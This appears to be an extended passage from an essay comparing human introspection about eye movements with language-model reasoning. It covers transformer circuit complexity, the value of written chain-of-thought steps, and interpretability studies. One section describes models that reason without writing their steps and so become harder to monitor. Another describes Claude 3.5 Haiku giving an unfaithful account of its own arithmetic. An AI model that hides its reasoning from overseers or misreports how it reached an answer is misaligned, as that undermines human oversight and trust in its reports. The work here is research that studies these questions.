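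A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and photographs gave similar results. The estimated chance of a "yes" was 14% for an object that the person had neither fixated nor named, 33% for one they had fixated but not named, and 63% for one they had named but not fixated. So remembering an object influenced people's answers more than having looked at it. About a quarter of participants would have been more accurate if they had said yes to the objects they had named and no to the rest.

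The rise from 14% to 33% could reflect a little real memory for fixations. Clarke and colleagues think it more likely that people remembered some objects they hadn't named, since they had been asked to name only about five.

The last experiment removed most of what participants could use to infer how their eyes had moved. Each of 28 participants made a quick eye movement to a single cross, knowing they would be asked about the movement. On half the trials the cross jumped while the eye was moving, which often forced a correction. Immediately afterwards, participants watched an animation of an eye movement and said whether it was theirs. Average accuracy was 52%. Five people did better than chance and three did worse. Regardless of how their own eyes had moved, people tended to say a movement was theirs if it went straight to the cross and not theirs if it overshot and came back.

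These results come from artificial tasks, and a moving dot is a strange way to show someone their own eye movement, but other methods lead to similar conclusions. Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, asked 17 people to search a crowded picture for three seconds and then click on twelve places where they had looked. The overlap between clicks and fixations was 26%. Chance was 21%, and the researchers put the highest achievable score at 66%, so people got about a ninth of the way from chance to the maximum. In some trials a spotlight followed the person's gaze and dimmed everything else, showing them where they were looking, but this raised the overlap only to 28%.

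*You think you know where you looked?* (Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, 2016) compared people's recall of where they had looked in a scene with their guesses about where other people would look. According to a later summary in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* (Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, 2018), their recall was no better than their guesses. This is strong evidence that people infer where they looked rather than remember it, because guesses about others can't draw on memory of one's own eye movements.

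In *Analysis of human-oriented facial signals of the domestic dog*, people who viewed dogs' faces reported looking at fewer regions than they had fixated. The proposed explanation is that they based their reports on ideas about which features should be informative, such as the mouth, and on striking details, such as a visible tongue.

### Movements that nobody planned

Marti and colleagues suspect that people report where their attention went instead of where their eyes went. If so, people should notice an eye movement whenever their attention goes with it. Mahon and colleagues tested this with eye movements that people make by mistake. Participants saw a ring of six orange circles, five of which turned red, and had to look straight at the one that stayed orange. On many trials, an extra red circle appeared at the same moment. In the first experiment, participants' eyes went to the extra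 circle on 658 of 1,296 such trials.

After each trial, participants said whether their eyes had gone directly to the target. Across two experiments, they reported only about a quarter of their errors. When they reported an error, they were usually right, about 90% of the time in the first experiment. Two of the researchers also took part in the first experiment and missed most of their own errors.

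In the second experiment, the target and the extra circle each contained a letter C, facing either forwards or backwards. Participants had to say which way the target's C faced. If their eyes had first gone to the extra circle and its C faced the other way, they answered about 39 milliseconds later, so they had apparently processed the wrong letter. The delay was about the same whether or not they knew they had looked at the wrong circle. Attention to that circle didn't make people aware of having looked at it, though they were more likely to notice when their eyes had stayed there longer.

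The delay is an indirect measure, since attention spread across the whole display might also cause it. If it reflects attention to the extra circle, then attention isn't enough to produce a report, and Marti's explanation must be narrower. People may be able to report shifts of attention that are part of their search plan, but not shifts forced by something on the screen. This would fit Marti's finding that the fixations participants failed to report landed on red letters less often than the ones they reported.

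The newest experiments more closely parallel the supposed contrast in Yarbus between a smooth impression and a jumpy record. When people follow a moving object, the eye turns smoothly but keeps falling behind, and it catches up with small saccades. The person feels only the smooth movement. Klanke, Ohl and colleagues (2026, *In pursuit of saccade awareness*) had people track a moving target and say on each trial whether they had made a catch-up saccade. Striped bands above and below the target's path flickered too fast to see, but a catch-up saccade could make them briefly visible, which gave people a sign of the saccade as it happened.

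People saw the bands more often when they made a catch-up saccade, but they had almost no ability to tell whether they had made one. Neither training nor asking them to make the saccades deliberately improved this. Each experiment had only eight to ten participants, but the reports and the recordings come from the same people on the same trials.

Ericsson and Simon's theory can accommodate these findings if the plan to find a red letter passes through working memory but the command that moves the eye does not. But the theory then needs an independent way to establish what was in working memory. Otherwise, any accurate report can count as evidence that the information was there, and any failure as evidence that it wasn't.

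### Reports of how hard the search was

People seem to keep track of how much they have learned about each object in a scene, even if they can't say exactly where their eyes went. Stewart, Ludwig and Schütz (2022), in *Humans represent the precision and utility of information acquired across fixations*, showed people five objects for a second and a half, then let them choose two they would prefer to be tested on. The test was to turn a picture of one object to the angle at which it had appeared. People tended to choose objects they had fixated, and they were more accurate on those.

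Participants in Reyes and Sackur's *Introspection during visual search* (2014) did easy searches, in which the target stood out from everything else, and difficult ones, in which they had to look for a combination of features. After each trial they estimated how many items they had scanned before deciding.

People could make such an estimate by noticing how long the search took or how much their eyes moved. Reyes and Sackur controlled for response times and eye movements to see whether anything else contributed. They concluded that people can monitor the mental process directly in simple tasks like these.

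That would be real access to a process, and it is evidence against a strict reading of Nisbett and Wilson. But anyone who asks "how many items did you scan?" is assuming that the person scanned items. A parallel search could also feel easy or hard, and someone asked for a number might turn that feeling into a number. Serial and parallel processing are difficult to tell apart even with precise response times, so a low estimate for easy searches is better evidence that people can sense effort than that they can count steps.

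In *Introspective access to implicit shifts of attention*, Reyes and Sackur (2017) tried to remove the clues from which people might infer an answer. Just before the display, they presented a barely visible cue meant to guide the person's attention without the person noticing that anything had changed. People who don't know about the cue can't include it in their reasoning, but their reports of how complex the search had been still partly reflected how the cue had guided their attention. This is better evidence for access than the earlier study, though a person might still have noticed that the search went smoothly without knowing why.

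In May 2026 Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, reported another kind of access, this time to errors in perception. They used three well-known biases:

- People who briefly see a large number of dots underestimate how many there are.
- A circle's apparent size depends on the size of the circles around it.
- When a moving object disappears, people remember it as having travelled further than it did.

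The participants made all three errors, but when asked which way they had gone wrong, they tended to know. For the circles and the moving object, a cartoon fish, they showed this awareness from trial to trial. Most psychologists had assumed that people have no access to such biases.

Perlmutter and colleagues take this as a sign that people have deeper access to their internal processes than researchers have traditionally allowed. Inference could explain some of it, because a person who sees large circles around the target may know that the circles make it look smaller, and answer accordingly. The result also concerns the direction of an error, and someone can know that their estimate was too low without knowing the steps that produced it.

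### General beliefs about how search works

Inference can explain accurate reports only if people have fairly good beliefs about their own vision. Mazor, Siegel and Tenenbaum measured these beliefs in four online experiments, reported in *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate*. People saw a target and the items that would surround it, and predicted how long they would take to find it. They did the searches only afterwards, so their predictions could not rely on memory of those searches.

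People's predictions of their search times were related to their actual times, even for unfamiliar letters from a medieval alphabet. They correctly expected searches for a combination of colour and shape to slow down more than colour searches as the number of items grew. They also had some knowledge of their own abilities. In the largest experiment, with 200 people, the average correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.10 for a person's own times and 0.04 for somebody else's. Both are small, partly because the searches all took similar times. In the experiment with the medieval letters, the correlations were much higher, at 0.44 and 0.41, but the advantage for one's own times was not quite significant.

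Beliefs like these would let someone give a plausible account of a search without remembering it. They would also explain why clicks made after one viewing of a display fit another viewing almost as well. A report based on such beliefs will usually be roughly right, so a researcher can't distinguish it from a memory by checking only its accuracy. The researcher also needs to check it against a detail of that particular search that wouldn't follow from general beliefs, such as the order of fixations in a repeated display.

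Another way is to look for a case where the general belief is wrong, and Mazor and colleagues found one. People took no longer to find a red square among green ones when there were more green squares, but they had predicted an extra 18 milliseconds per item, or about half a second more for 30 items than for one. They seem to have expected to check the squares one by one.

The bonus scheme encouraged people to overestimate their times, and having to give a number may have led them to reason instead of following their intuition. Mazor and colleagues also asked people for predictions, not for accounts of a search they had just done. But if people use the same beliefs when they look back, a mistaken idea of how finding a red square works could lead them to sincerely describe a step-by-step search that didn't take place, even without a lapse of memory.

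## Where a language model's computation is serial

Step 5 of the argument is that a language model reaches its answers by a process with serial parts. This is easier to check than the same claim about human vision, because engineers designed the model and know which of its calculations depend on the results of others, whereas psychologists have to infer the steps of vision from response times and eye movements.

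Such waiting happens in two places: between the layers of a forward pass, and between one forward pass and the next.

### From layer to layer and from token to token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates all the lists in two stages. First, attention adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to each token's list. Then a feed-forward network transforms each list separately.

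Much of this runs in parallel. Within a layer, the computer can update the lists for a thousand tokens at the same time, so the model doesn't need a thousand steps to read a thousand-token question. But layer 2 can't update a token's list until layer 1 has updated the lists for that token and the ones before it.

The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass. In an ordinary transformer, the designers fix that number before training, and a harder question doesn't get more layers. If a model has 100 layers and answers immediately with a single token, its longest chain of dependent layers is 100, however long the question is.

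Writing a token extends the chain because the token enters at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all 100 layers to reach. If the model writes 500 tokens before a one-token answer, it makes 501 passes, and the chain can be 501 × 100 = 50,100 layers long. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working in a hard maths problem.

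Later passes can use the lists of numbers that earlier passes computed as well as the written words. But layer 40 can use only what layer 39 produced for the earlier tokens. A result that first appears at layer 100 can get back to layer 1 only through a written token. Any chain of dependent steps longer than the stack of layers therefore has to pass through the text. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens.

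### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E from left to right, with a ball under cup A. Someone makes six swaps, each between the cups in two positions. Where does the ball end up?

A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap has an easy job:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
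| 2 | 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B D C E A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A D C E B |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | A C D E B |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | D C A E B |

The ball is in position 3. The model needs only the previous row and the next swap to write each row. The thousandth row would be no harder to write than the first, except that the model would have to find the right swap in a longer list.

A model that answers at once can't write any rows, so it has to do all the work within its layers. It could use a layer or two for each swap, but then its depth would limit how many swaps it could follow. A better method is to combine neighbouring swaps. Swaps 1 and 2 together move whatever is in position 1 to position 4. Swaps 3 and 4 move whatever is in position 4 to position 1, and swaps 5 and 6 move whatever is in position 1 to position 3. The model can work out these three at the same time, because none of them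 depends on where the ball is. It can then combine the first two results, and the result of that with the third.

This takes three rounds instead of six. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left to combine, so 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds. But the number of rounds still rises with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same, so this method also fails with enough swaps. The theoretical question is whether another method needs only a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are.

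### Shallow circuits and long ones

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through in a row, so it measures serial time. The size is the total number of gates. Three classes of problem matter here, and in all three the size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length:

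- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a constant depth, which means a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

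Combining swaps in pairs is an NC1 method because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. NC1 contains TC0, which contains AC0.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a fixed-depth transformer answering at once can solve only problems in TC$^0$. They assumed that the model's numbers have "log precision", so the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million tokens, that is on the order of 20 bits, which is similar to real models. They attribute the limit to the transformer's parallelism, which makes training on a massive scale practical but keeps each pass shallow, and they expect any other design that can be scaled up in the same way to have similar limits. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

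Written steps remove this limit. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if a circuit with a given number of gates can solve a problem, some fixed-depth transformer can solve it with about that many written steps. In their proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate at each step, so each pass has to compute only one gate, however deep the circuit is. Suppose the circuit has inputs x and y, gate 1 computes NOT x, and gate 2 computes y AND the output of gate 1. If x is 0 and y is 1, the model first writes 1 for gate 1. On the next pass, attention fetches y and the 1 the model just wrote, the feed-forward network computes the AND, and the model writes 1 for gate 2.

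Written steps add computing power only if their number grows fast enough with the input's length. Li and colleagues showed that if it grows only with the logarithm of that length, a model answering at once could do just as well in theory. A shallow circuit can try every possible sequence of written tokens in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, which is few enough to try, but a hundred steps allow about 10³⁰, which is too many. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems. The cups need one written row per swap, so their number of steps is proportional to the input's length.

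### Which assumptions are still unproved

The claim that a model can't track the cups without writing depends on a conjecture. In 1986 David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a problem about rearranging five items, using only a very shallow circuit. If a TC0 circuit could track the cups, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1. Most theorists believe that it doesn't, but nobody has proved it. (With four cups or fewer the argument fails, because the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure that TC0 circuits can exploit.)

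This problem appears to remain open, although AI systems settled many others in theoretical computer science in 2026. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) listed it as a fundamental open problem. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) noted that researchers couldn't rule out threshold circuits (the kind that define TC0) for any explicit problem once the circuits were deeper than a small constant, even if they were still fairly shallow.

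The largest batch of new results since then is in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7. None of their titles concerns TC0 and NC1. One of them sets a new limit on circuits of depth three, which *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes as breaking a four-decade-old barrier, but those circuits have no majority gates, so the result is about AC0.

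In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem for circuits that add and multiply instead of using AND and OR gates. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't give a way to separate the traditional complexity classes, such as TC0 and NC1.

Part of the theory doesn't rely on any conjecture. Li and colleagues proved that a model that answers at once can solve only problems in AC0 if its numbers have a fixed number of digits, however long the input is. AC0 circuits can't track the five cups, or even tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Strictly speaking, Li's result applies to any model that does its arithmetic in 16 or 32 bits, although the limit might appear only with extremely long inputs.

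The earlier TC0 proofs assumed that rounding happens only at the end of a sum, but real computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Li and colleagues repaired the proof for fixed-point numbers but left the question open for log-precision floating-point numbers, the kind that real models use.

All these theorems are about what happens as inputs get longer, so they don't imply that a particular model will fail at six swaps, or at sixty. They also describe what a transformer could do with the best possible settings, which training may not find.

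### What happened when models had to learn the task

Li and colleagues therefore trained transformers on a slightly more general version of the cups problem, in which each move could rearrange all five items. When the models had to answer immediately, they were right about 20% of the time in most cases, the same as guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well unless they had only a few layers.

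The models that wrote steps also had an advantage in training, because their examples included every intermediate arrangement. To separate this advantage from the benefit of reading the steps back in, Li and colleagues trained a third group of models to predict the intermediate arrangements without receiving them as input. These models didn't do well on the task, which is good evidence that written steps help because later passes can use them.

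The results on other tasks fit this explanation. One task was to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7. Addition is easy to do in parallel, and models with few layers could solve this task at reasonable lengths without written steps, though written steps helped with longer inputs. Another task was to square a number, take the remainder after dividing by a prime, and repeat with the result. Starting from 3 with the prime 101, the sequence is 3, 9, 81, 97. This task was hard for the models without written steps, but a one-layer model could do it perfectly with them.

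Li and colleagues trained these models from scratch on one task at a time, with steps they had designed. When a chatbot writes its own reasoning text, some lines may not contain what the next pass needs. The experiments show that written steps can carry a serial computation, but not that they always do.

### Serial steps that never reach the page

A model can take a short series of dependent steps without writing any of them, because each pass goes through many layers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced an example inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

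The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate result, although the word "Texas" didn't appear in either the question or the answer.

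The trace also included a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which didn't go through Texas. The two routes ran in parallel within the same pass, and both contributed to the answer. It would therefore be too simple to say that the model "really" reasoned in two steps. (Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture of routes when the model added two numbers.)

This kind of evidence is stronger than an eye-movement record in one respect: the Anthropic researchers could replace an internal feature and see whether the model's conclusion changed, though only for features their method had identified. Yarbus could record where a viewer looked, but he couldn't replace what the viewer had taken in at one fixation to test its effect on the viewer's conclusion.

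A model can write a lot without taking extra serial steps. Researchers have tested this by having models write filler tokens, such as a row of dots, in place of reasoning. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, models that wrote dots did no better than models that answered immediately. Li and colleagues think their theory predicts this result. A dot is the same whatever the previous pass computed, so it can't carry a result from the model's last layer back to its first.

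In 2024, however, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers that benefited from dots. One task was based on deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible groups of three, and checking one group doesn't depend on the result for another. Each dot adds a position where every layer can do some calculation, so the model can check more groups at once. The models learned to use the dots only with training designed for that purpose.

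The two findings are compatible because filler tokens allow more parallel computation but don't add serial steps. They can help with a problem that divides into many independent parts, but they can't carry the order of the cups from one token to the next, so they can't help a model follow more swaps. The length of a model's reasoning text is therefore poor evidence of how serial its computation was, because some tokens may carry results forward while others may only provide room for more parallel work.

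### How much current models can do without writing

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which measures which maths problems models can solve without written steps. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong student in maths competitions would need. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. Models AISI had tested before solved problems that would take at most about six minutes.

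That is a large increase, but 40 minutes estimates how hard a problem is for people and doesn't measure how many serial steps the model took. A student might spend most of that time trying one approach after another, while a model could consider several at once. The model may also have learned a fact or a shortcut that makes the problem much easier. Townsend's point about response times also applies, because a task that takes a person a long time may have a shallow parallel solution.

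Part of the increase may come from better general training. Pretraining, a model's first and longest stage of training, teaches it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Researchers measure success with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to the model's design also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps.

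Better prediction would plausibly have this effect, because text on the internet often leaves out the working. A model predicts the next word of a proof or a program better if it can work out an unstated result within a single pass. But we can't tell from a correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning whether the model has learned to take more dependent steps or to do more in parallel at each step.

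A looped transformer performs more serial steps by sending its internal lists of numbers through some of its layers several times before it writes a token. If a block of 20 layers runs four times, the chain is 80 layers long, although only 20 of them are distinct. Designers call this recurrent depth. In September 2026 several outlets reported that Astra uses it, and Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes the worry that it will lead models to do more of their reasoning out of sight.

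So far the change in depth seems modest. In response to the reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His remark appears in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese edition of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. If he is right, extra depth alone probably doesn't explain the jump from six minutes to 40, though there is no reason to expect difficulty, measured in minutes, to rise in proportion to depth.

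Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also discusses whether looping explains why Astra writes less reasoning text than earlier models. He thinks it more likely that stronger models make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives his view some support. It reports that Ouro, a family of looped models, wrote about the same amount of text on most tasks when the number of loops was increased from four to eight. The extra loops evidently didn't substitute for writing in these models, although they might in a model trained to write less.

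A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops still has constant depth, so the TC0 result should apply to it too. Only a model that could run more loops for longer problems would escape the TC0 limit without writing anything.

### Where reasoning text fits in the comparison

So step 5 of the argument is true, but the role of written tokens is a problem for step 6, which compares a model's explanation to a person's impression of how they see.

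A model's reasoning text is part of its reasoning process, as fixations are part of looking. If the model had written different steps, or the viewer had skipped some fixations, the result might have been different.

Subject N gave her opinion that her eye had followed the curve only once the eye movements were over, so it could not have affected them. The same is true of the clicks that Marti's participants made after they had finished searching. A language model's after-the-fact explanation is similar to these reports. Step 6 is plausible for such explanations, but reasoning text is better compared to the path of the eye itself.

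Hulleman and Olivers describe visual search as parallel within a fixation and serial between fixations. Similarly, a transformer does a great deal in parallel during a forward pass and then writes a token. A stronger model may need fewer written steps because it can do more in each pass, just as an easy search takes fewer fixations. The analogy isn't exact, because the layers within a forward pass run one after another.

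Another difference is that a fixation brings in new information from the picture, while a token the model writes usually brings in nothing from outside. The token makes a result the model has already computed available to the lower layers.

A line of reasoning text also differs from a fixation in that it can be true or false. It can be both an input to the model's next pass and a statement that people read, but its use as an input doesn't guarantee that the statement is accurate. "The order is now B D C A E" can help a model track the cups, but a line can also influence the answer while giving a misleading account of why the model gave that answer.

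Some of the written steps may also have no effect on the answer. Yarbus's viewers kept looking for three minutes at a face they had probably recognised in the first second. A model may also keep writing after its internal activity has settled on an answer, and researchers can investigate this with probes. How likely this is depends on the problem. A model may correctly track the cups through thousands of swaps, but if TC0 is smaller than NC1, there must be some number of swaps beyond which it can't do so without the written steps. If the model could have solved a problem in a single pass, the text may have contributed nothing. For Astra, such problems now include some that take a strong student 40 minutes.

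## Explanations a model gives after its answer

Step 6 of the argument is most plausible for explanations a model gives after its answer. To test whether such an explanation is faithful, researchers need a separate record of the computation, and they have one for a simple sum.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95 without writing any steps.

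They found two main paths through the model's layers. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit, like looking up an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. Neither path contains the answer, but together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

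Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the sum in a conversation and, after it answered, asked how it got there. The model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer it gave in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the method people learn at school. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal connections until the answers came out right, and nothing in that process favours the school method.

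The reply would still help someone who asked "how did you get that?" because they wanted to check the result, even though it fails as a report of how the model reached its answer.

### How researchers trace the paths

Anthropic's researchers call this kind of trace an attribution graph, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. The researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret, since one neuron can respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, built from features, only a few of which are active at a time. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. People label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

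To trace one answer, the researchers run the original model and record which earlier tokens it attends to. They hold this attention pattern fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, so that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to the later feature's input.

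The graph maps these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's features and other elements, and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

A graph made this way is a hypothesis, because the substitute could reach the same output by a different route. The researchers therefore test it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened but the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That is what one would get by keeping the 9 in the tens place and adding 9 to 9 in the ones. (By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.)

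This result is the best evidence against the model's account of carrying the 1. In the school method, the tens digit can't be finished until the carry is known, so a disturbance in the ones should affect the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was the correct option, but not how it had picked out 1945. The graphs also contain error terms, which can't be interpreted.

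The graphs can also understate how many serial steps the model takes. Each feature in the substitute can contribute to every later layer, so a chain of similar features may appear as a single feature. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version of the method without this property showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the main method moved them all to the first layer. A graph is therefore better evidence that two paths run in parallel than of how many serial steps each path has.

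### Sums on circles

Later work found that another model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds by a different method that is also parallel. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in May 2026 by Goodfire, the AI company where many of those researchers work, gives a simpler one.

When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to make 14, and converts 14 into February. It represents each number as a set of positions on circles of different sizes. A circle works like a clock face: on a circle of 10, the number 17 sits at 7. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle separately:

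| Size of circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Llama does these small sums at the same time. The three results in the table fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. A circle of 100 can separate these three numbers, but large circles are less precise, which makes neighbouring numbers such as 13 and 14 hard to tell apart. Llama therefore combines a rough size with exact remainders, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

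Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's feed-forward network. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that network cut it only to 86%.

The researchers could also copy the internal result of one question into another. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a question about months into a sum, it tended to answer "14". This worked even for many questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these tests the copied result was the correct sum, so the model made its mistake later, when it turned the number into a month.

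The account is incomplete. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer the answer by moving positions on them, and they didn't study how the model turns 14 into February. Similar methods seem to exist elsewhere. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models, including this one, represent numbers as spirals and add by combining them.

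### A serial account of a parallel process

The addition case reverses the supposed contrast in Yarbus between an impression of one step and a record of many. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account has steps in a fixed order, because the tens depend on the carry, while the traced computation uses parallel paths.

A model's description of a series of steps is not, by itself, evidence that it took them. The series may come from the way people teach the subject. Mazor's participants made a similar mistake when they expected to check green squares one by one for a red one. Putting events into words can also make them seem sequential, because we have to mention one before another even if they happened together. But the model could still have explained faithfully that it estimated the size and worked out the last digit at the same time.

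The computation isn't wholly parallel, and Ameisen and colleagues show why it can't be. Whether a feature becomes active depends on a sum: a contribution from the first number, plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Call this sum f(x, y). Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same contributions, from 1 and 2 as first numbers and from 3 and 4 as second numbers. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side must be positive. But then at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that act like entries in an addition table provide it.

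Each path therefore has a few serial steps, but they aren't the ones in the explanation.

This was one exchange about one sum, with a model that is now two years old, so it can't show how often explanations are unfaithful.

### Why a second run might not explain the first

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that we should expect this kind of mismatch. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about the first run, such as the internal activity that produced the answer. If the model can't use those facts, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still only predicted text.

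Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He thinks they can still help people judge an answer critically, and he suggests that chatbots add a disclaimer when someone asks for an explanation.

A model that explains its answer in the same conversation can still use the lists of numbers from the passes that produced the answer. It also has the same internal connections, so it could repeat some of the computation and use the result. Faithful explanations are therefore possible in principle, but only experiments can show whether models do either of these things.

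Such experiments have to rule out inference, because a model could work out a likely reason for its answer from its training text. The same problem arises with people's reports of their own eye movements, since Nisbett and Wilson thought people also infer likely reasons for what they do.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have information about their own behaviour that an outsider couldn't learn. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing any reasoning. They then gave it the list task separately and checked its prediction against its answer.

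At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of tasks. The training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The model could have improved at predicting itself just by learning its habits from the examples, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples alone explain the improvement, the second model should predict the first as well as the first predicts itself.

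| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model did better at predicting itself, so the difference can't simply be that one of them is more capable. More training didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

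In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict its own behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

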